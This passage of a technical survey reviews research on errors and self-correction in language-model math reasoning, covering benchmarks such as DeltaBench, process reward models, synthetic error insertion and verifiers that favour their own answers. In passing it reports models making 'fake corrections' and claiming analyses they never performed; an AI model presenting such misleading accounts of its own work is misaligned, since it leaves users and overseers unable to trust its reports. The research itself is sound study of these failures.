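In the examples so far, a mistake has either carried through or disappeared without comment. Reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer, often go back over their work. A trace might continue after the 17 with "6 × 17 = 102, which is more than 100, so there are 16", and go on to reach 33. None of the three tails at the start of this section contains such a repair. The kept tail also returns to 16, but it gives no reason.

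Many of these second looks don't correct anything. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Beyond the First Error*, where a chord AB of a circle cuts off an arc of 120° and a point C lies on that arc. The model concludes that the angle ACB is 60°, questions this, repeats the same argument and concludes 60° again. The angle is actually 120°, because C lies on the shorter arc. By coincidence, the mistake need not affect the answer. The problem asks for the area of triangle ABC, and C is equally far from the line AB whichever arc it lies on.

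*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which has the best human labels for such traces. Its 1,236 traces, 562 of them on mathematics, come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and average about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections (16 on average), because single steps were too numerous and often too trivial to label. Annotators with postgraduate degrees then marked whether each section contains an error, helps to reach the answer, starts a new approach, or contains a correct reflection. The labels continue past the first error, unlike those in ProcessBench.

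He and colleagues found that about 67.8% of the reflections were useless and 27% of the sections were redundant. These shares may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers first filtered for traces that were likely to contain errors. They also count a reflection as effective only if it leads to the right answer, so a sound repair in a trace that later fails for another reason may not count. The three models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may reflect better.

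Among the errors in the mathematics traces, 25.3% were reasoning errors, 15.7% were misunderstandings and 15.4% were calculation errors. Even models that check their work therefore make calculation errors. Across all subjects, these made up 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's errors and 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's.

Other work also finds that models rarely repair their own mistakes:

- *FoE* (2026) sorts a model's responses to its own errors into true corrections, refusals to correct and fake corrections, in which the repair is only apparent. When a trace contains several complete solutions, true corrections are much less dominant in the later ones than in the first.
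- *First Try Matters* (2025) concludes that training on reflective traces helps because it improves the first attempt, and not because it teaches models to fix errors.
- Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own mistakes on grade-school problems without outside help, and that DeepSeek, a much more accurate model, corrected 16.7%. But DeepSeek made only about 30 mistakes, so its figure stands for about five corrections.

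Self-correction also makes traces hard for people to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and four of them had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a trace contained revisions or branches. In response, Chen and colleagues built a program that draws these connections, using the premise-linking method of Mukherjee and colleagues, and shows how an error spreads.

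Labelling every step after the first error as wrong works for a solution that never revises its earlier steps, but here it would also mark the correction of the 17 and the correct final answer as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* suggests treating a solution as a graph in which later steps can delete or change earlier ones. The trace then contains an error after the 17 and is free of errors once 16 replaces it.

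Yang and colleagues keep a label for each step and add two rules for steps that follow a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on the mistake is labeled wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new and error-free approach, is labeled correct. OpenAI's o1 applied these rules to produce most of the 1.7 million training labels, and people who checked a sample of its verdicts and explanations accepted 96.3%. Monte Carlo labeling can mark a wrong step as correct if the model that completes the solution repairs the mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to fix this by asking a language model whether the later text had to correct the step.

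Yang and colleagues also tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other each solution contained a mistake and its later correction. The table gives the share of solutions that each PRM judged correct.

| PRM | Error-free solutions | Self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
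| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

They count the lower figures as failures. But on ProcessBench, a verifier that rejected the step with the 17 would get full credit, whatever steps followed. So whether 27% is a bad score depends on whether the verifier has to choose among final answers or find mistakes.

Labels on later steps seem to help slightly when the task is to choose among answers. Yang and colleagues trained one PRM on all the steps in their solutions and another only on steps up to the first error, then had each PRM choose among 64 solutions to each problem. On 500 MATH problems, the first PRM chose a correct solution 79.2% of the time and the second 78.0%. A third PRM, trained only on steps up to the first error but with extra solutions to match the first PRM's number of labels, also reached 79.2%. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 problems, the three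 PRMs got seven, six and five answers right, respectively.

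## Omissions, unjustified leaps and misread problems

Step-local corruption replaces a true sentence with a false one. Some solutions with natural mistakes contain no false sentence until the end, and some contain none at all. For the counting problem, whose answer is 33, the table compares three such mistakes with an ordinary corrupted step.

| Mistake | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| False step | 25 multiples of 4; 16 multiples of 6; the numbers in both lists are the multiples of 24, and there are 4; 25 + 16 − 4 | 37 |
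| Omission | 25 multiples of 4; 16 multiples of 6; 25 + 16 | 41 |
| Misreading ("or" as "and") | A number divisible by 4 and by 6 is a multiple of 12; 100 ÷ 12 is 8.33; 8 numbers qualify | 8 |
| Unjustified leap | 4, 6, 8 and 12 qualify among the first 12 integers, which is a third; 100 ÷ 3 is 33.3; 33 numbers qualify | 33 (correct) |

A program or a language model can easily insert the false step by changing step 3, leaving steps 1 and 2 alone, and recomputing step 4. The new step 3 is false because 12 is in both lists but is not a multiple of 24. Corruption can therefore produce errors of logic as well as wrong arithmetic.

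The solution with the omission contains no false statement before its conclusion. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and 25 + 16 is 41. The only false claim is that 41 answers the question. To see that it is false, a reader has to think of the numbers that are multiples of both 4 and 6, which the solution never mentions. An annotator would have to mark the last step, although the real fault is a missing step before it.

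In the misreading, the arithmetic is correct and every step agrees with the others, so a verifier can't find the mistake by comparing each step with the earlier ones and has to check the wording of the problem. Step-local corruption cannot create this mistake halfway through a solution, because the earlier steps, such as the count of 25, follow the correct reading. It would have to change the first step and rewrite everything after it. The nearest inserted error in FG-PRM is the context inconsistency, such as 3 apples where the problem has 2. A reader can catch that by comparing two numbers, but the solution with the misreading in the table does not quote the problem.

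The leap gets the right answer by dividing the upper limit by 3 and rounding down, which is not a valid rule. It gives 2 for the integers up to 8, but 4, 6 and 8 all qualify. It gives 33 for the integers up to 99, but the true count is 32. The rule fails only when the limit leaves a remainder of 3 or 8 on division by 12, so it works for ten limits in every twelve, and a reader who tried a few values could easily miss the problem. A sound solution would use the fact that the pattern repeats every 12 integers, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 qualifying numbers up to 96, and then add 100 for a total of 33.

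The rule-based corruption closest to a leap is the premature step that Zhu and colleagues call a "logic error". The steps that the program skipped would justify that step, whereas rounding 100 ÷ 3 has no sound justification.

### Right answers that do not follow

Yoshida and colleagues assigned 634 labels to wrong answers, 111 of them for ignored, invented or misinterpreted conditions. Unjustified leaps, however, are most likely to go unnoticed when the final answer is right.

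*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether right answers come with sound reasoning. The researchers collected 204 competition problems, 146 that ask for an answer and 58 that ask for a proof, and had two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, solve them. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then judged whether the reasoning was sound, with access to the official solutions. A different expert reviewed the labels in each of three rounds. The table covers the problems that ask for an answer.

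| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary contest of the China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public training set | 56 | 52 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 49.6% |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but reasoned soundly on only 39.7%. About half of the correct answers therefore had a flaw in the reasoning, which agrees with what the ProcessBench experts found on Omni-MATH, although the models here are stronger.

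Guo and colleagues also classified each flawed solution by its main type of error. Logical fallacies account for 59.8% and "solution by guess" for 34.1%. Calculation errors, circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities make up the remaining 6%. Solution by guess, a category that FG-PRM lacks, means drawing a general conclusion from particular examples or from a pattern the solver has spotted.

Their examples show what guesses look like at full length:

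- One problem asks for all non-negative integers m and n with (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m². The model tries n from 0 to 6, looks at common factors for a few more values up to 10, and concludes that n = 0 is the only solution. That is correct, but the solution contains no argument for larger n.
- Another gives f(0) = 1008 and two inequalities, f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1) and f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5), and asks for f(2016)/2016. The model assumes that f is quadratic, which the problem never states, and gets the correct answer of 504. A sound solution applies the first inequality at x, x + 4 and x + 8 and adds the results, which gives f(x + 12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x + 5). Together with the second inequality, this forces equality everywhere.
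- A third asks for the largest possible root of a fifth-degree polynomial whose roots are all real. The model assumes that the other four roots are equal and finds 4. It then writes that "discriminant analysis" rules out anything larger. Nothing larger is possible, so the sentence is true, but the solution contains no such analysis.

None of these is a sound solution with one bad sentence. To produce the second by inserting errors into a correct solution, someone would have to replace the correct argument with a different one that happens to reach 504.

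The figure of 49.6% depends on a strict standard. One problem asks for the probability that an intelligence station uses password A in week 7. The model correctly works it out week by week, then checks it unnecessarily with a general formula, making two sign errors that cancel out. Guo and colleagues count the solution as flawed. The graded solutions also average only about five steps, although both models reason at length before writing them, so some of the gaps may be only in the write-up. The error types are even less reliable. Guo and colleagues class one geometry solution as having a calculation error in the last line, but the model had already put a corner of the triangle in the wrong place four steps earlier. Their text also gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flaws, but their table gives it as the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

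Guessing can also produce correct answers to inequality problems. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) commissioned 200 new problems from International Mathematical Olympiad medallists for *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. About half ask for the best constant in an inequality, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C cannot exceed 2. A model can then answer 2 without showing that the inequality holds with C = 2 for all other positive a and b.

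Sheng and colleagues added four automatic judges to the check on the final answer. The judges look for conclusions drawn from toy cases, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and wrong calculations, and a solution passes only if no judge flags an error. Across 29 models, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points compared with checking the final answer alone. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% and its successor o3 scored about 31%. Some of the drop is probably due to false alarms. On solutions labelled by people, the toy-case judge was right in 86% of the cases it flagged and the logical-gap judge in 95%, but the calculation judge was right in only 68%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be more rigorous.

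Letting models run code may make unjustified leaps more common. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compared seven models' solutions with and without Python on competition problems where code is useful but not sufficient. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with code. Among solutions with right answers, errors shifted away from arithmetic and towards logic and unsupported assumptions, because the models ran searches instead of deriving results. A search is a complete argument if it covers every case, as when a program tests every integer from 1 to 100 to confirm that the answer is 33. Testing n up to 10,000 in the problem about 2ⁿ and 3ⁿ leaves all larger values unproved.

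The measured loss of rigour is modest, however. The share of reference solution steps with no counterpart in the model's solution rose from 46.2% to 48.8%, and valid solutions that take another route also score worse on this measure.

### Why gaps are hard to catch

*R-PRM* (2025), which trains a verifier to reason before scoring, gives a typical example of an omission that other PRMs missed. A solution has to test numbers in ascending order, but it skips 19 in step 7 and goes on to 23 in step 8. Two strong PRMs gave step 8 scores of 0.99 and 0.86. The step's claim about 23 may be true, so a verifier can detect the problem only by working out which number should have come next. *R-PRM*'s verifier did this and gave the step 0.05. This is a single example chosen to show the method's advantage, but one would expect this failure from a PRM that judges whether each sentence is plausible.

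Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, asked four small open models to judge whether the answer follows in 150 grade-school solutions, each shown in three versions: intact, with a required step deleted, and with an invented supporting fact. The models accepted between 78.0% and 98.7% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of the invented facts, 4.7% of the deletions and 2.0% of the intact solutions, so it noticed flaws almost only when there was a sentence to object to. The smaller models are less informative; one of them answered "valid" 148 times out of 150.

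Outside mathematics, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted errors into models' reasoning about images of moral situations. Readers flagged only 39.4% of omissions, compared with 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of hallucinations.

Language models judge solutions better when told which errors to look for. When Guo and colleagues asked QwQ-32B whether whole solutions were correct, it scored 52.9 on ordinary F1, with flawed solutions as the positive class. Adding a list of error types that included guessing and circular reasoning raised the score to 66.7, and checking one step at a time with the same list raised it to 74.3. These scores are less impressive than they look because most of the solutions are flawed, so a judge that rejected every solution to the 146 answer problems would score about 75.

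A list can also make a judge too strict, since mathematicians often leave out steps. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025), which sorts the failures of model-written proofs into eleven types, the judge rejected one proof as incomplete because it used a theorem that the problem had not mentioned. The researchers overruled it. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded proofs, lets a proof cite any theorem that a reader can find immediately, for example in a Wikipedia article. But the models were told not to call steps trivial, so a grader has to assume that a model that does so cannot derive the step. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs its auditing model to count skipped intermediate steps as flaws even when the final answer is right, and Pandit and colleagues treat a proof that ends without covering every case as wrong. These standards differ, so the same gap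 may be an error under one and acceptable under another.

### Deleting a step

The obvious way to insert an omission is to remove part of a solution. The result depends on which part is removed and whether the later steps change too.

| Change to the counting solution | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete step 1 | 16 multiples of 6; 8 numbers in both lists; 25 + 16 − 8 = 33 | Harmless: anyone can count the 25 |
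| Delete step 3, keep step 4 | 25; 16; 25 + 16 − 8 = 33 | Right answer with an unexplained 8 |
| Delete "− 8" from step 4 | 25; 16; 8 numbers in both lists; 25 + 16 = 41 | Wrong answer that ignores step 3 |
| Delete step 3 and rewrite step 4 | 25; 16; 25 + 16 = 41 | The natural omission |

*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), which trains models to prefer correct steps over corrupted ones, uses the third method. One of its prompts, for the "omission of calculation terms", instructs a model to delete a term from the current step so that the calculation comes out wrong. The error is confined to that step, and its label is reliable. But the sentence about the overlap remains on the line above, so a verifier can find the error by comparing the two lines, which it couldn't do if a model had forgotten the overlap and never mentioned it.

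Deleting a whole step and keeping the rest does not imitate a natural omission well, because the later steps still use the deleted step's result, which the solver in a natural omission never had. The remaining text can also reveal the deletion. For example, step 3 of the counting solution begins "Steps 1 and 2 both counted the multiples of 12", which makes no sense if either step is deleted.

Deletion is already used on a large scale, though for a different purpose. *Mind the Gap* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 588,000 examples to find gaps in solutions and write the missing steps. It made the examples from detailed model solutions with at least six steps, removing one or two intermediate steps from those with up to ten and one to three from longer ones. It always kept the final step, and it left a fifth of the solutions whole so that the model would also learn when nothing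 is missing.

*Mind the Gap* treats the gaps as incompleteness rather than errors, because experts often skip steps they find trivial. Its model, trained on solutions with deleted steps, filled gaps in two public training sets, where the omissions are natural. A small mathematics model trained on one of the filled sets averaged 3.39 points more on six tests than the same model trained on the original set. Filling at random places gained only 0.64 points. Practice on deleted steps therefore apparently taught the model to find gaps that other writers had left. But these were mostly gaps in sound solutions, so the result does not show that the model would notice a forgotten overlap.

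Deleted steps are a problem for a verifier because many deletions do no damage. Madiraju concedes that passing a solution with a deleted step is defensible when a reader can infer the step from the rest. Another of his experiments suggests that this is common. He deleted an intermediate value from a chain of reasoning and had Gemma-4-E2B, one of the small models, continue from there. It reached the right answer 41.6% of the time after an early deletion, 77.5% after one in the middle and 97.9% after a late one. When he replaced the value with a wrong one, the figures were 18.6%, 22.5% and 34.5%. If a model can nearly always recover from a late deletion, the label "wrong" on the following step will often be false.

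Deletion can do more damage in a solution that depends on a general argument. If the statement that the pattern repeats every 12 integers is removed from the sound version of the divide-by-3 solution, the solution goes from the first 12 integers to the first 100 without a reason, much as the natural leap does. But a careful reader who fills this gap gets a valid proof, while one who tries to fill the gap in the natural leap discovers that its rule is false.

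### Changing the problem

A program can also insert an error by changing the question instead of the solution. *PRMBench* (2025), which tests PRMs on inserted errors, allows the model that writes the flawed cases to modify the question as well as the steps.

Attaching a correct solution to a changed question is a good way to produce misreadings. For example, a correct solution to "How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by both 4 and 6?" can be attached to the same question with "or". This gives the misreading in the table at the start of this section, in which the arithmetic is correct and the steps are consistent. The same method can produce solutions that ignore a condition. In the egg problem from Yoshida and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 157 because it overlooked that there were at least 200 eggs. Without that condition, 157 is the smallest answer apart from a single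 egg. A designer could therefore delete the condition, collect a correct solution, and restore the condition to get the same mistake the model made.

The method still requires the designer to guess which words a model is likely to misread. It also makes the position of the error less clear than step-local corruption does, because each step may be true until the last one applies the result to the wrong question. Changing the question does not always make the solution wrong. If the counting problem ran from 1 to 101, all four steps and the answer of 33 would still be correct.

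Other projects change the problem and then let a model solve it, so the model makes the mistakes itself. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) removes a premise from a well-posed problem and records where the gap is. People checked its 274 test problems, which cover six kinds of change. If the counting problem lost the words "from 1 to 100", a good response would ask for the range or point out that there are infinitely many such integers. Assuming a range and answering 33 would be what the paper calls silent hallucination. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) includes a very long response in which a reasoning model bases its answer on its own assumption. These are natural examples of invented conditions, but they don't cover ignored conditions, where the model fails to use information given in the problem.

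Madiraju added premises instead. One grade-school problem about a man called Jones contains no prices. When asked for a total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", a model replied that the problem contains no financial information. When the premise was "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it multiplied by 14 and answered 42. Across four models, the share of responses that called the question unanswerable was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the added premise was usable. Madiraju points out that accepting a premise from the person who asks the question is reasonable, so answering 42 is hardly a reasoning error. But the difference suggests that a model is less likely to question a condition it can use in a calculation, which could also help invented conditions survive in its own solutions.

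Making a theorem false may be the most useful change for producing natural errors. *BrokenMath* (2025) does this to competition-style statements and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) to results from recent research papers, and both test whether models claim to prove the false versions. Any claimed proof of a false statement must contain at least one wrong step, which the model wrote itself and which probably looks convincing. This holds only if the statement really is false, which takes work to establish at research level. Reviewers for *Beyond Benchmarks* check the full paper and discard a statement if it is no longer clearly false. An expert still has to read each proof to find the wrong step.

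## Training a model on inserted errors and testing it on its own

Wu and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, took their idea from self-driving cars. One driving program had learned only from recordings of good driving, and on a real road it drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the program to steer back. Wu and colleagues similarly inserted errors into correct solutions and tried to teach language models to recover. They picked tasks so simple that a program can produce nearly every mistake the models make. A program could not do this for omissions or misread conditions.

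### The experiment

The experiments use three small open models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The two tasks are multiplying random four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. In a correct Sudoku solution, every move fills a cell that has only one possible digit left.

They trained two versions of each model for each task. The clean version saw only correct solutions. The error-trained version saw the mix described earlier, in which one solution in five has one to four errors at random steps. For each inserted error, a program replaces the correct step with three steps:

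1. the wrong step
2. the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake"
3. the original correct step

Wu and colleagues left the wrong step out of the training loss, so training did not reward the model for predicting it. The model could still read the step, and the loss covered the admission of the error and the correction.

To decide what kinds of error to insert, they trained clean versions of Qwen and a fourth model, Gemma-2-2B, on multiplication and read through the models' mistakes. They then adjusted the error frequencies to get the best accuracy from Gemma-2-2B, which they kept out of the main tests. The next table lists the six kinds of error, with invented examples for the step 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252.

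| Kind of error | Example result | Share in additions | Share in other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry error: a column that sums to 9 is treated as 10, or the reverse | 106,252 | 50% | – |
| Add a random number from −10 to 10 | 96,259 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Add a random number from −100 to 100 | 96,189 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Replace one digit with any other | 92,252 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with another within 2 of it | 96,352 | 12.5% | 25% |
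| Replace two neighbouring digits at random | 96,712 | 20% | 40% |

For Sudoku, half of the inserted errors are illegal moves. The other half fill a cell that still has more than one possible digit, so some may place the right digit too early. Training on illegal moves alone did not teach the models to correct anything.

### What the models learned

The error-trained versions gained less than five percentage points of accuracy on multiplication. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained roughly ten points and Gemma gained nothing.

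Accuracy is a weak test for Qwen on multiplication, because its clean version already solved 92% of the problems. A model that repaired 40% of the remaining failures would gain only about three points. Wu and colleagues therefore measured correction directly. They cut off a solution after its first wrong step and had the error-trained model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right. Half of the tests used inserted errors, and half used natural errors made by the clean version of the same model. The table gives the recognition rates that they report in their text.

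| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Even in Qwen's multiplication, where recognition held up best, correction fell from 99% to 40%. Of every 100 natural errors, Qwen corrected 40, admitted 38 without fixing them, and did not admit the other 22. It repeated the original wrong step exactly in a quarter of these 60 failures, or 15. Wu and colleagues write elsewhere that models "almost always" repeat the mistake after admitting it without correcting it, but 15 is fewer than half of the 38 errors that Qwen admitted and did not fix.

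Giving the admission and correction more weight in the loss made little difference to the results. More random sampling, which might have helped a model find a different answer on its second attempt, also had little effect.

The measure is strict because it doesn't count an admission that comes more than one step late. In one printed example, the model misses a mistake but corrects an error near the end of the solution.

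### How closely the inserted errors matched

Wu and colleagues used multiplication to test one possible explanation, that the program inserted the wrong kinds of error. They collected 100 solutions with calculation errors from the clean version of a model and cut each one off just before its first wrong step. The program then generated 10,000 wrong versions of that step. These included the model's own wrong step, digit for digit, in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

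That is less demanding than it sounds, because for most steps the six kinds of error can produce fewer than about a thousand different wrong results, and 10,000 attempts will produce nearly all of them. The probabilities are better evidence. The program gave the exact wrong step a probability above 15% for 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's.

Wu and colleagues conclude that training often included the models' own typical errors, but the models did not learn to correct them. They describe the inserted errors as matching the natural ones overall but not in context.

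### Matching the content and matching the context

The content of an error is what the wrong step says. Its context is the problem and the place in the solution where the error occurs, including what the model would itself write there. For a particular wrong result e at step i,

P(e at step i) = P(error at step i) × P(e, given an error at step i).

The match check starts at a step where the model has already gone wrong, so it compares only the second factor, the content, and the first factor could still be very different.

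Wu and colleagues did not estimate how much the inserted errors differ from Qwen's natural ones, but their published settings allow a rough estimate. A four-digit multiplication has seven steps, four products and three additions. The program chooses among them uniformly, so three sevenths of the inserted errors fall in additions. Half of those are carry errors, so carry errors make up about 21% of all inserted errors. They must make up at least 70% of Qwen's natural errors, because the other kinds spread their probability over too many results for any one to get above 15%. The check shows a good match because it requests a wrong addition whenever Qwen got an addition wrong, but Qwen was mostly trained on other errors.

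Even if inserted errors matched natural ones in frequency and wording, they could still be easier for the model to catch. Suppose a model handles the carry correctly in 95 additions out of 100. The program inserts errors without regard to which additions the model can do, so about 95% of inserted carry errors land on additions that the model would get right. The model can catch these by redoing the sum. In the other five additions, the model makes the carry error itself, writing 106,252, for example. When it redoes the sum, it gets 106,252 again, so the check doesn't reveal the error.

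This account is an inference that Wu and colleagues did not test, but it fits several of their results. If Qwen's errors were spread evenly over the seven steps, an accuracy of 92% would mean it got about 99% of steps right. Nearly all inserted errors would then fall on steps Qwen can get right, and it caught all the inserted errors. The repeated mistakes also fit, and Wu and colleagues take them to mean that the original wrong step is still the most likely one for the model.

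But the account cannot be complete, because it predicts that Qwen would recognise almost none of its natural errors in multiplication, and Qwen recognised 78%. This may be partly because the errors came from the clean version, which does not make exactly the same mistakes as the error-trained one. A model might also notice that a result looks wrong, for instance from its last digit, without being able to compute the right one. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may learn to compute a step and to check it separately, without learning to use the check to change the computation.

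An experiment could separate the explanations by inserting errors only at steps the clean model gets wrong, sometimes using the model's own wrong result and sometimes a different one. If the model flags only the different result, and then "corrects" it to its own, the shared calculation is the cause.

The Sudoku result is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move takes much less work than finding one, whereas checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it. Recognition still fell furthest on Sudoku, from 94% on inserted errors to 8% on the model's own. But Wu and colleagues checked only for multiplication that the inserted errors matched the model's own, so the inserted Sudoku errors may be of the wrong kinds. Only the multiplication result therefore supports the claim that good coverage is not enough.

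The models are also tiny by current standards, and the tasks have short solutions in a fixed format. Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its own attempts, but they did not train any model that way for comparison.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, varied something else, who appears to have written the error. In the internal condition, the wrong text stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. In the external condition, the same text is in the user's message. Tsui ran 14 open models that do not produce long reasoning traces, and scored a reply as correct if it reached the right final answer. He defines the blind spot as

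1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0 means that the model does equally well in both conditions, and 1 means that it never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows mean accuracy on the three test sets and includes a variant in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

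| Test set | Source of the error | In the model's reply | In the user's message | In the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | Simple rules, such as off by one | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 GSM8K solutions | GPT-4.1 | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| 448 PRM800K solutions | Natural errors by another model | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The effect of a single word suggests that these models can often make the correction but do not start it. Tsui traces this to training data. In several common instruction-following datasets, the median reply has no sentences that start with a word such as "Wait" or "However", while in two large datasets written by reasoning models the medians are 30 and 170. Reasoning models had small blind spots or none.

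The comparison has some weaknesses. A model that reads a wrong solution in a user's message can ignore it and solve the problem from scratch, so 88.1% on grade-school problems doesn't necessarily mean it found the error. Some failures in the other condition are empty replies. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes the error's position as well as the speaker, so he limits his claims to the conversational role.

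More importantly, the "internal" errors were inserted rather than made by the model. Tsui chose inserted errors to rule out cases in which a model fails because it lacks the knowledge to correct itself. In a separate test, he showed models their own natural errors as if a user had written them, and they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This set has different problems from the three above, including factual questions, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the drop from at least 62% is very large, and the change of speaker can't explain it because the errors were in the user's message in both tests. Such a drop would be expected if models usually repeat their own mistakes when they check their work.

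The difference between inserted errors and a model's own mistakes also explains why two training results seem to conflict. Tsui reduced the blind spot by 76.0% by fine-tuning a model on only 5,306 examples of errors with corrections, whereas a similar method did little to help the models of Wu and colleagues with their own mistakes. Tsui measured the blind spot on inserted errors, which the models of Wu and colleagues also handled well after training.

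### Checkers that resemble the solver

Two studies of whole answers support the idea of a shared mistake without requiring a model to interrupt itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems and judge their own and other models' solutions, on nine problem sets that include mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured a verifier's gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's overall accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted solutions are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

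Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions, larger within a family of models and largest across families. They shrank as the solver and verifier became more alike. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their family. Lu and colleagues suggest that recent models may also gain little because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so Qwen3 may have left fewer errors for a second check to catch.

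*Verification Mirage* (2026) has a tighter control, though its questions are about medical images. Six models judged the same fixed set of wrong answers without being told which model had written each one. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each answer was, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own. A separate verifier from another family would avoid some of this bias, even if it were trained only on inserted errors.

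### Inserted errors during pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, reached a much more encouraging result than Wu and colleagues. They trained small language models from scratch on program-generated, school-style word problems. All arithmetic is reduced to remainders on division by 23, so calculation is easy and the remaining difficulty is ordering the steps. A typical problem gives the numbers of backpacks, studios and classrooms in several schools in terms of one another, and the solver has to compute each quantity after the ones it depends on. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity whose inputs are not yet known.

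The program inserts the same mistake into the training data. Before each step, with a set probability, it writes the name of a quantity that cannot be computed yet, then a marker that means "go back", and then the correct step. Ye and colleagues kept the total amount of text the same, so the data with mistakes contained fewer problems than the error-free data.

On problems with 23 operations, longer than any in training, a model trained on error-free solutions reached 78% accuracy, and one trained with a 50% chance of an error at each step reached 94%. Excluding the errors from the loss made little difference, and the models didn't learn to insert errors into their own solutions. The next table gives average accuracy across all the test sets, most of which contain problems longer than those in training.

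| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error-free solutions | 91.8% |
| Inserted errors before 20% of steps | 96.2% |
| Inserted errors before 50% of steps | 97.5% |
| A random later step as the "error", 10% | 95.5% |
| A random later step as the "error", 50% | 74.6% |
| Error-free, then fine-tuning of a small set of added weights on inserted errors (20%) | 85.2–92.9% |
| Error-free, then fine-tuning of all weights on inserted errors (20%), with twice the text | 96.9% |

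The fourth row is the corruption that takes the least work to produce, because the program only copies the name of a quantity from later in the same solution. Some of these "errors" are harmless, since steps can often be reordered. At low rates these errors still helped, probably by teaching the model not to skip ahead, but at 50% they did serious damage.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether their models can detect their own mistakes. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the quantity the model has just named is ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time overall, but only about 60% of the time on the model's own mistakes. Ye and colleagues read the 60% as a sign that the model often "regrets" an error, since a probe that mostly predicts "ready" would otherwise miss nearly all of them. Still, the drop from 99% shows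 again that detection is much worse on the model's own errors.

Using the probe to make the model retry a step raised accuracy only from 78% to 80% on one set of 23-operation problems. A perfect detector raised it much more.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Wu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
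|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Existing models | Models trained from scratch |
| Inserted error | A wrong number or Sudoku move | A quantity named too early |
| Steps with an inserted error | About 7% in multiplication | Up to 50% |
| What a correction requires | Recomputing the step | Choosing another quantity |
| Main evidence | Recognition and correction of errors, and accuracy | Accuracy |

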